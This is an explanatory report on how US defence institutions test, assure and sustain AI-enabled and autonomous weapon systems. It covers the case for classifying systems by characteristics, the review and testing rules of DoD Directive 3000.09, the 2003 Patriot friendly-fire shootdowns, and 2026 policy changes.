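# Assurance and Sustainment of AI and Autonomous Weapon Systems: Classifying Them by Common Characteristics

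## What assurance and sustainment mean for a weapon system

Assurance of a weapon system is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that it will do what it should, and nothing unacceptable, in its intended use. Sustainment is everything needed to keep the system working and fit for its mission once troops have it, including repair, updates, retesting, data, staff and money. Armed forces do both for almost everything they buy. They developed their procedures for hardware, and later for software whose behaviour engineers wrote out line by line. Some military systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data, and some choose and carry out actions without an operator directing them. The established procedures still work for a number of these systems, including autonomous weapons that navies fielded decades ago, but work poorly for others.

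Most of the public documentation on this problem is American, and much of it comes from the Department of Defense. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that the Trump administration has rebranded the department as the War Department, though the older name remains in federal law.

### The terms, and who does the work

Engineers split much of assurance into verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation checks that it meets the user's real need. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states in its glossary that validation should happen "in the most realistic environment achievable". A system can pass verification and fail validation if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the need. Most of the evidence for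 both comes from test and evaluation, in which a military uses trials, simulations and analysis to measure a system against its requirements and in realistic use. The glossary has no entry for assurance, but the guidebook recommends the assurance case, a document that makes claims about a system and supports each with an argument and evidence.

The nearest term in US law to sustainment is "product support". An earlier wording of the statute, reproduced by FindLaw, defined it as the package of functions required to field a system and maintain its "readiness and operational capability". PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4324*, a summary of the law, lists maintenance, supply, technical data, training, continuous support of IT systems and personnel among those functions. Under the current text, in Civic Source's *10 U.S.C. § 4324*, each covered system must have a life-cycle sustainment plan, which an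 official called the product support manager develops and updates. A related provision, on GovInfo, requires the services to keep reliability data from their tests and use it when they estimate support costs, so test results affect sustainment planning before a system needs repair.

The developer, usually a private contractor, designs the system and runs the first tests. The program office, the government team that buys, fields and supports the system, plans and pays for the government's tests. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), a chief developmental tester chairs the group that drafts the program's master test plan. Developmental testers then check whether the system meets the technical terms of the contract. Operational testers, who work for separate agencies in the services, find out whether ordinary troops can accomplish a mission with it under conditions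 close to combat. Once the system reaches units, maintainers take over. They are the technicians who repair it and load its updates, and the engineers, often at the original contractor, who write those updates.

The military services must get written approval for the operational test plans of their major programs from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who advises the Secretary of Defense. The director also reports the test results to Congress before full-rate production. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* has set the policy for this testing since December 2024.

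That outside check has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number had risen only to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), the audit agency of Congress, found that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight the office can provide. It identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. The office now has fewer expert testers for any extra work that new kinds of system require.

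### One piece of software, from requirement to patch

A small, hypothetical program in a strike aircraft stops the pilot from dropping a bomb so low that the blast would hit the aircraft. The requirement is that the software shall lock the bomb release when height above ground falls below 500 metres, and keep it locked until the pilot resets it. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code, built around a single comparison between the altimeter reading and the number 500.

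Verification is quick. A second engineer checks the code against the requirement. Testers feed in 499, 500 and 501 metres, then a missing reading and an absurd one, and check each result. They don't need to test every height up to the aircraft's ceiling, because anyone reading the code can see that it handles 501 and 5,000 metres the same way. Developmental testers then fly the software on an instrumented aircraft, where it locks and resets as required.

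In operational test, ordinary crews fly low attack runs through hills. Whenever the aircraft crosses a ridge, the reading briefly drops below 500 metres, the lock closes, and a busy pilot loses the run. The software fails the test even though it meets its specification. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence of the Department of the Air Force (DAF), in which a system that fails operational test goes back to developmental test. The program office rewrites the requirement to let the lock open by itself once the aircraft is back at 500 metres, the contractor changes the code, and both groups of testers repeat their work. This time the software passes and goes to units. The service declares initial operating capability when a regular unit can use the system effectively, and full capability later, sometimes several years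 later.

Then the aircraft gets a larger bomb, which needs 700 metres. Updating the software for it is a sustainment job. A programmer adds the new figure, and testers check it. They also rerun all the old tests with the old bomb, because a change in one place can break something elsewhere. Engineers call this regression testing, and computers can do much of it automatically. Maintainers load the patch and record which aircraft have it.

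This sequence depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook because ordinary software usually meets them. Testers need a written specification to verify the software against. The software has to behave repeatably, so that a result from the test range still holds on the next flight. And the evidence has to stay valid until someone changes the code, so that maintainers know when to retest. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes traditional software as producing the same outputs from the same inputs until a person updates the program.

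Real programs meet the conditions imperfectly. Specifications have gaps, and an enemy can make sound code obsolete by changing tactics. The National Academies committee judged that the strict separation of developmental from operational test, which worked for most Air Force weapons over 70 years, fails for both software and AI. With ordinary software, much of the problem is speed, because programmers can change code every week while the test sequence takes years. Continuous, automated regression testing fixes much of this, but it does not help when nobody can write the specification.

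### How a learned component is made

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. GAO uses the example of software that recognises submarines in video. It would be very hard to write rules that cover every submarine at every angle and in every light, so developers instead collect many images, and people label the ones that show submarines. The developers also choose a model, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the model's answers are too.

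Training adjusts them. A training program runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and calculates an error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. For a single weight *w*, the step is:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with *w*, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, until the error stops falling. This procedure is called gradient descent.

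Developers keep some labelled images out of training and test the model on them. Machine-learning engineers call some of these images "validation data", a much narrower use of "validation" than the military one. If the results are poor, the developers add data, alter the model or train it for longer. When they are satisfied, they commonly freeze the weights and install the model. The installed model then makes a prediction for each new image, such as a score of 0.93 for "submarine", and other software or a person decides what to do about it.

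An AI model improves only while it is being trained, so the general description of AI in GAO's 2022 report, as software that continually gets better at its tasks, does not fit a model with frozen weights. The Department of Defense's guidebook distinguishes this "offline" learning, where the weights are frozen after training, from "online" learning, in which the system continues to learn from new inputs in real time.

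The first difference from the bomb-release lock is in the specification. "Recognise submarines" is a requirement, but nobody has written down in detail what counts as a submarine. The model has to learn that from labelled images. Most modern image recognition uses deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights that can number in the billions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Software Systems* (2025) warns that design and code reviews may therefore yield little evidence that such a network is safe or reliable.

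A frozen image classifier will often give the same answer to the same image every time, although GAO calls AI "not always deterministic". Its answer to a slightly different image is harder to predict. The National Academies explain that a tiny change to the input, even one too small for a person to see, can have a large effect on the output. The testers of the bomb-release lock could learn about thousands of heights from a handful of trials, but testing a classifier on two photographs of a submarine reveals much less about how it will handle a third. This puts statistical limits on what any number of tests can show.

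The evidence can also become outdated even if the code and weights don't change. GAO gives the example of a model that predicts vehicle breakdowns. If developers train it on vehicles in the desert, it may do worse elsewhere. Directive 3000.09, the US defense department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, already requires the service that owns such a weapon to watch for changes in the operational environment, as well as in the design, that call for more testing.

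### AI and autonomy are different things

The Department of Defense treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of getting the task done, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Since 2012 its directive has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition applies whether the software that selects targets was written by a programmer or produced by training.

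The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship-defence gun in service since 1980, is autonomous and rule-based. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles using criteria that engineers programmed. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017, used machine learning but was not autonomous in the form that GAO described in 2022. Its computer vision picked out objects of interest in surveillance video, and people decided what to do about them.

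The guidebook's example of a system that is both learned and autonomous is a hypothetical driverless ground vehicle. A learned component interprets the camera images, while the route planner may follow complex hand-written rules. The vehicle drives itself on clear roads but can pull over at a construction site and call a remote operator, so its autonomy varies within a single trip. The department advises testing each AI component alone and then inside the complete vehicle, because some interactions appear only there.

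Some software is neither learned nor autonomous. GAO describes an aircraft-maintenance program that diagnoses the cause of a malfunction by applying rules from experienced maintainers to information that users enter in a set format. GAO classes this program as the oldest type of AI, and the guidebook also counts rule-based programs as AI, but GAO's report otherwise uses the term only for machine learning. For assurance, the maintenance program is much more like the bomb-release lock than the submarine detector.

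A planner therefore cannot tell whether the conventional method will work for a system from its being labelled "AI" or having autonomy. Finding out late that it won't is expensive, so planners need to recognise such systems while there is still time to buy, design and staff for the difference. Retraining a fielded model, for instance, depends on a platform that can record sensor data and send it back, and the National Academies committee points out that the program office has to account for this in the requirements for the platform and its sensors. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in March 2025 that the department identify the difficult systems by a list of shared characteristics.

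## The case for sorting systems by characteristics instead of by a definition of AI

In *Safe and Effective* (2025), a CNAS report on how the Department of Defense tests AI and autonomous systems, Wallin proposes a list of characteristics that create new problems for assurance or sustainment. The department's acquisition officials could use the list to recognise affected projects early in development, and might give them extra resources and oversight. Wallin prefers this to writing one comprehensive definition of AI, and to relying on vendors and program offices to report which of their systems contain AI.

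The executive summary gives several reasons to sort systems by characteristics instead of by a definition of AI. Broad definitions cover older systems that testers already understand, so they spread scrutiny over projects that don't need it. Vendors and program offices are poor sources of information about their own AI, and testers may receive some learned components without being told. Mistakes are also cheapest to correct early in development. Planners should therefore look early for the troublesome properties themselves. The summary does not name the characteristics to use for sorting. It mentions two sources of difficulty, the lack of explanation for an AI system's choices and its sensitivity to training data, but does not make either a criterion.

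Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security questions, had made a similar recommendation five years earlier in *Trustworthy Autonomy*. They urged testers to identify which features of a system make traditional test methods misleading and which do not. They saw no agreement on what counts as AI after years of debate, and thought testers did not need it.

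### Definitions cover too much and too little

The department's 2018 AI strategy, as GAO summarises it, defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Holding an aircraft at a set speed and altitude was such a task until autopilots took it over. The definition arguably also covers Phalanx, the Navy's rule-based gun. Testers know how to test autopilots. Porter and colleagues write that existing tests work for systems whose only freedom is to choose their next action, because it is usually clear what to measure.

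When Wallin launched the report, he worried that the department would move too slowly because it was "lumping everything together", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. His example was an AI-enabled personnel system, which needs very different tests from a weapon.

Tightening the definition creates the opposite problem, because it can exclude systems that need special testing. At every stage of acquisition, Porter and colleagues had seen systems whose performance and risk normal testing would probably misjudge, and some published definitions of AI and autonomy would exclude many of them. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a booklet from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes "highly-automated" systems from autonomous ones, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed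 or anticipated and choose their own course of action. A planner who relied on this distinction alone would rightly exclude a simple autopilot, but would also miss a submarine detector that only labels images for an analyst, even though the detector is much harder to test.

### What programs report about themselves

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the department's central AI office, asked acquisition programs to report whether they involved AI. Porter and colleagues say it received no responses, although its own count of such programs was several hundred. They add that budgetary or political concerns may have influenced the result. Program managers may also have disagreed about what "AI" meant or ignored the request, and the lack of responses is consistent with all of these explanations.

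GAO found similar confusion when it surveyed 39 organisations across the department. It reported in 2022 that the department had no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying or tracking it. The JAIC had by then built an inventory, which listed 685 budget accounts with AI activities. Only 135 of those activities, about one in five, had appeared in the department's information technology budget submission, partly because budget rules exempt technology inside weapon systems from this reporting. The inventory left out both classified work and activities funded by the operations and maintenance budget, and the JAIC could not estimate how many activities it had missed.

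In September 2023 the department issued a memo on common terms for data and AI, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject. Three months later, GAO found that the department still could not fully identify its AI workforce or say which posts needed AI skills. A shared vocabulary may reduce honest confusion, but it does not help when a manager wants to stay off the list. All this evidence concerns government offices, so it shows little about how vendors report, except that a program office can hardly pass on what its vendor has not disclosed.

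### Hidden AI

Hidden AI is a learned component that a system's testers or users do not know about. Suppose the supplier of a missile-warning sensor replaces a hand-written filter with a small neural network that does the same job better. The sensor's specification and outward appearance do not change. Testers who believe the filter still follows written rules will check a few values around each threshold, as they would for the bomb-release lock, and assume that everything in between is safe. That assumption does not hold for a neural network. No one will ask what data the supplier used for training, or whether it represents the places where the aircraft will fly.

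There is less public evidence that AI has been hidden from testers than that it could be. CNAS's summary warns of hidden AI without giving an example, and confirmed public cases are hard to find. When programs did not answer the JAIC, a central office could not see their AI, but the programs' own testers may have known about it. Porter and colleagues describe a closely related problem in several systems, where proprietary restrictions prevented testers from seeing how the software made decisions, even though the design would otherwise have been transparent. Those testers did know that the software made decisions.

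There are good reasons to suspect that hidden AI exists, though it is not a documented pattern. The JAIC's inventory report called AI difficult to track because it is a capability inside other systems rather than a separate kind of system. Undiscovered components leave no record, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### What a late fix costs

Engineers have long believed that an error costs more to fix the later someone finds it. One wrong sentence in a specification can affect large amounts of code, many tests and the user manual, all of which need changing if the error is found at the end of a project. In a 2004 NASA paper, Stecklein estimated the increase for large projects such as a military aircraft. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in 171 software projects and did not find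 it. The table shows both results for errors in requirements.

| Phase of the fix | Stecklein: relative cost | Menzies and colleagues: median minutes per error |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 |
| Design | 3–8 | 9–10 |
| Building or coding | 7–16 | 10–13 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 | 24–33 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 | No data |

The differences in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues found only one significant increase, which was threefold. They also found the older evidence thin, because nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook and its related works, and the raw data behind the classic figures was generally unavailable.

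Their own result is hard to apply to weapons. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and many of the projects produced software for banks, consumers or medical devices. All the projects used a development method that has frequent early reviews and is promoted by the employer of two of the paper's authors. The data also stops before delivery, the point where Stecklein's estimate rises most steeply.

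One earlier case in their review, a missile-defence system with a million lines of safety-critical code, is closer to the subject. The cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing. Barry Boehm, who wrote the 1981 textbook, attributed this slow rise to a process that dealt with architectural risk early.

Opinions differ on whether frequent updating removes the effect. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and short development cycles have made late changes much easier. McConnell (2001) argued that iteration makes no difference, because code, tests and documentation depend on the requirements whether a team delivers once or in many increments. Neither was writing about learned components, for which retesting may be a large part of the expense. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said at the CNAS launch that AI updates may come in hours and days, whereas some older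 command software received a new version every couple of years. A supplier working at that pace can correct a model quickly, but the Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from particular test results. After each correction, testers may therefore have to revisit questions they had settled.

Some omissions are expensive to fix even when a supplier can update the software quickly, because they involve the hardware or the contract. For example, a system may lack a recorder for the sensor data needed for retraining, or the government may lack data and software rights. Without rights to the decision software, testers may have to negotiate for access once the supplier has little reason to grant it. Porter and colleagues recommend that programs secure both the recorder and the rights. These few decisions are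 hard to reverse, which can justify early identification without a general law about the cost of late fixes.

### Objections to a list

A list of characteristics could be as vague as the definitions it replaces if officials argue about whether a system is "adaptive" as they now argue about whether it is "intelligent". Porter and colleagues recommend avoiding contested words and giving each characteristic a technical definition based on what a system can do, not how commanders intend to use it. They criticise the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 because it categorised a weapon by how it was operating at the time, but testers cannot know in advance how much independence the weapon will warrant.

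They also prefer sliding scales to categories. Scales may be more accurate, but an official deciding whether a project gets extra money needs a yes or a no, so somebody still has to set a threshold. Where to set it is at least a narrower question than what intelligence means.

Disclosure is a harder problem because the supplier may be the only party that knows whether a component learned its behaviour from data. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to share this information. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes similar contract clauses for Britain, along with a standard "system card" that sets out the evidence about a system. These measures would help, though a main contractor can only disclose what it knows about parts from its own suppliers. Officials can establish some other characteristics without the supplier's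 cooperation, for example by testing whether a weapon fires without an operator's command.

Program managers also have a motive to keep their systems off the list. Extra oversight means more work and possible delay, so a manager may describe a system in whatever way avoids it. CNAS implicitly addresses this by pairing the oversight with resources, which would give managers something to gain. But the summary says only that identification could "potentially" unlock these resources, and the department has been cutting its operational test office. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf calls that cut a sign of faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s. If programs on the list get more paperwork and no additional help, managers will have little reason to be more forthcoming than they were with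 the JAIC. Independent checks would make evasion harder, but they also need expert staff, so the objection remains serious.

Any list of characteristics will also become outdated. If the department had written one in 2018 around image recognition, it might have missed agentic systems, which use a language model to plan and carry out many steps with software tools. Careful wording can keep a list useful for longer. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon has remained usable since 2012 because it describes what the weapon does without mentioning a particular technique. Officials would still have to review the list regularly, and they should remove entries as well as add them, because testers eventually learn to handle problems that were once new.

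### Four requirements for a useful characteristic

The argument for the list, together with the objections to it, suggests four requirements for any characteristic on it.

Planners must be able to identify a characteristic early, before the contract fixes the sensors, the data rights and the test budget. One suitable characteristic is whether anyone can write down rules for the task. A program office can work out while it drafts the requirements that nobody can do this for recognising submarines. "Performs badly in fog" does not qualify, because testers may discover it only once the system exists. Other facts, such as a subcontractor's decision to use a neural network, emerge only during design or in a later update, so officials need to check again at those points.

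Someone outside the program must be able to check a system's listed characteristics, or the list is just another form of self-reporting. Two competent inspectors should agree on whether software contains a trained model if they can examine its files and development records, but they could disagree indefinitely about whether it is intelligent.

A characteristic must predict something specific that the program will have to do, buy or staff. "Complex" predicts only trouble in general, which does not help anyone write a budget. If a model was trained on images of one region, for example, the program should expect to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, before troops use it in another.

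Finally, a characteristic must separate new problems from old ones. GAO notes that the department's acquisitions of complex software have long suffered from slow procurement and a shortage of skilled workers. A characteristic that predicted only those difficulties would pick out many conventional software projects. AI adds a need for large data sets, computing power and continuous monitoring. "Safety-critical" meets the other three requirements but fails this one, since it applies equally to the bomb-release lock. Porter and colleagues make the same distinction with landmines. A simple pressure mine and a mine that combines data from several kinds of sensor both determine, without an operator, whether a valid target is present. Testers understand exactly what sets off the pressure mine, so they can predict its behaviour in conditions they have never tried, but they need much more direct evidence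 about the multi-sensor mine.

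## Whether the machine selects and engages targets on its own

Although the multi-sensor mine needs a lot of direct evidence, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover it. That policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes all mines. The department issued the first version in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator still decides after activating them, and some categories need extra approval. Autonomy in this sense is the most established candidate for a list of troublesome characteristics.

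### What the operator still decides

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. It may still be operator-supervised, which means a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon does not need permission to start one. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense definition, it can still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in on the target in the last seconds, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

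An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, for example by sending a weapon after a particular formation of six enemy tanks at a known crossroads. A particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group, so an operator who sends a weapon to look for that model anywhere in a valley has left the selection to the machine.

The directive prohibits none of these categories. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) writes that some campaigners mistook the 2012 version for a moratorium, while some department leaders treated its review process as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

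### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must confirm that testing was realistic, that trained operators can understand the system and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use.

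The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from this review and excludes some systems from the directive. The table shows how the department's rules apply to some typical cases.

| System | Category | Senior review | Directive's testing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Apply |
| Gun that shoots down missiles attacking its own crewed ship, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Apply |
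| Drone that searches an area and picks a tank to attack | Autonomous | Yes, twice | Apply |
| Mine | Excluded | No | Do not apply |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system | Excluded | No | Do not apply |

Supervised weapons that protect bases or uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, provided they engage equipment and not people. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt.

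These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on how the weapon recognises its targets. If a contractor replaced the programmed criteria in a ship's gun with a neural network, the gun could keep its exemption. By contrast, an offensive weapon would need both approvals even if it used only a few simple, readable rules.

The decision about whether a weapon needs review also starts with people close to its program. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but its working group on autonomous weapons advises on a particular case only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity about who decides when a review is necessary. It reports that an official, asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process, would not comment on individual systems. Kahn cites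 a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and saw no evidence of a change by March 2023. There is therefore no public record to show whether senior review finds assurance problems that ordinary testing misses.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

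### What the directive demands from testers

The testing rules also cover exempt weapons, whichever acquisition route the program takes. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and include an enemy who adapts. For weapons that contain AI, the Department of Defense also wants proof that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. The reprogramming test is unusual because it measures how well the program will be able to sustain the weapon before the weapon needs any repair.

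After the initial operational test, the military must collect data from the system and test further changes to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The most specific rules on retesting use two engineering terms. An operating state is a variable, or a set of them, that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states the system can move between. A simple, hypothetical gun that needs an operator's consent might have this one, where 1 marks a permitted move:

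| From | To search | To track | To ask operator | To fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Ask operator | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The gun can reach "fire" only through "ask operator". If an update adds an automatic mode, the last entry in the "track" row changes from 0 to 1, and the gun can then fire without the operator's consent. When the matrix changes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may order a new operational test of the whole weapon. The Director may also order extra tests of new or revised states.

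This works well for software with explicit states but is less useful for a learned component. If engineers retrain the network that determines what the gun tracks, every entry in the matrix can stay the same while the gun starts tracking different objects. The general duty to test changes still applies, but only to an "appropriate" degree, and testers cannot tell from the matrix that a large retest may be necessary. Officials could avoid this problem by counting the network's weights as part of the operating state, although nothing in the directive suggests that its drafters meant that.

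A separate rule is better suited to learned components. The military must repeat the senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Most of these triggers concern operating conditions rather than code. The rule doesn't help with exempt weapons, because they have no senior approval to compare the changes against.

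### Cases that strain the definition

Phalanx, the US Navy's rule-based gun, is an autonomous weapon in its automatic mode. Aegis, the combat system that has linked radar and missiles on Navy warships since 1983, is one too. Its crew can set criteria in advance, such as a track's speed, height and heading, and in its most automatic mode Aegis fires on anything that meets them unless someone intervenes. The Navy has tested and maintained both systems by largely conventional means. Engineers can read the criteria, testers can fly targets just inside and just outside them, and very little else looks like a missile skimming the sea towards a warship. When enemies build faster missiles, the Navy has to revise the software.

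Offensive weapons of this type are also old. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks radar transmitters without an operator's help. An American version would presumably need senior review today, even though radar signals are comparatively simple to recognise.

Drones that lose their radio link are harder to classify. If the link failed after an operator had selected a target, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing it. In that case the drone is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If the same drone lost its link before anyone had chosen a target, and then chose one itself, it would be autonomous. Outsiders may be unable to tell which happened. Some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously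 in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

The two situations have a lot in common for testers. Once the link is lost, nobody can correct a drone that switches from the chosen truck to a similar one driving past. Testers need evidence that the drone will stay on the right truck through smoke, shadow and traffic, whether or not a person chose that truck. The main thing they learn from the semi-autonomous label is that the period without supervision should be short.

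The label is even harder to apply to groups of drones. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm after a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks or whether that would be a new selection that nobody approved. Just Security recommends that the department define more tightly what counts as a specific target group. A tighter definition would help lawyers, and it would also let testers write a pass-or-fail test for when the swarm must give up.

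Some weapons can also change category without a change to their code. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. The directive classifies a weapon partly by its intended use, so a weapon with no intended autonomous mode counts as semi-autonomous even if it could operate autonomously. Porter and colleagues advised against classifying weapons by intended use. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon in a way that would require senior review, which limits the legal risk. But if they get approval late, testers may have little evidence about the mode in which the weapon will be used.

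Software that recommends targets to a person, by contrast, can fall outside the directive completely. When it is part of a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the testing rules apply. When it runs separately in a headquarters, the Department of Defense can decide it is not a weapon system, even if the same error would send a missile to the same wrong building. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security similarly calls for the update to settle how to classify AI agents that plan operations.

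Other policies cover software outside the directive, but some are weaker. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The department's tenets for responsible AI encourage such monitoring, but GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that they come from a memo, not a formal instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when managers might reasonably not know yet.

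### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An automated weapon can be unsafe even when people can read the rules it follows. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, classifies radar tracks by programmed criteria. It can then recommend a launch to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

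The British Ministry of Defence's Tornado inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Its crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

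A person therefore approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew. Under the directive's definitions, the battery was operating like a semi-autonomous weapon. The system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and found that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight and control.

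The task force also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, compared with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. This rate is crude, since many aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, but it shows why testing had not settled the question. A test program could fly hundreds of friendly aircraft past a battery without revealing an error this rare.

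Patriot's errors were easier to trace than a learned classifier's would have been. Investigators could compare the Tornado's speed, height and course with the system's criteria for a missile and see how the aircraft had met them. Engineers could then narrow the criteria, replay the recorded track to confirm that the software no longer classified it as a missile, and rerun old tests to check that it still recognised real ones. It was also clear that narrower criteria might let an unfamiliar missile through.

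If a neural network had made the same mistake, engineers could have reproduced it from recorded data but might not have found the cause in the network's weights. Adding the Tornado's track to the training data would probably have corrected that case. It could also have changed how the network classified other aircraft, in ways no engineer could predict by reading the weights.

The advantage applies to only part of what went wrong. The failed identification equipment, the missing communications and the crew's trust in the computer would have been just as dangerous with a learned classifier, and just as easy to find. Traceable faults also weren't always fixed promptly. The second shootdown came ten days after the first, before a full inquiry could report. The task force found that electronic identification problems had appeared in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody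 had fixed them.

### The rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the department to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest available. The memorandum also ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. These methods may matter more for assurance than a revised definition would.

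The order followed a dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic. AP reports that Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. Part of Anthropic's argument was that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

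The same report describes a new edition of the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, and it envisions systems in which AI would do so "with human monitoring". In the directive's terms, that would be a move from semi-autonomous towards operator-supervised systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine is not public, so outsiders cannot check how firm the plan is.

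In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into statute and add testing criteria. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists further requirements, including a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a repository for failures and near misses. The records and the repository would make an investigation like the Tornado inquiry easier, though a record of a learned component's "logic" may contain little more than its inputs and scores. The committee gave much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

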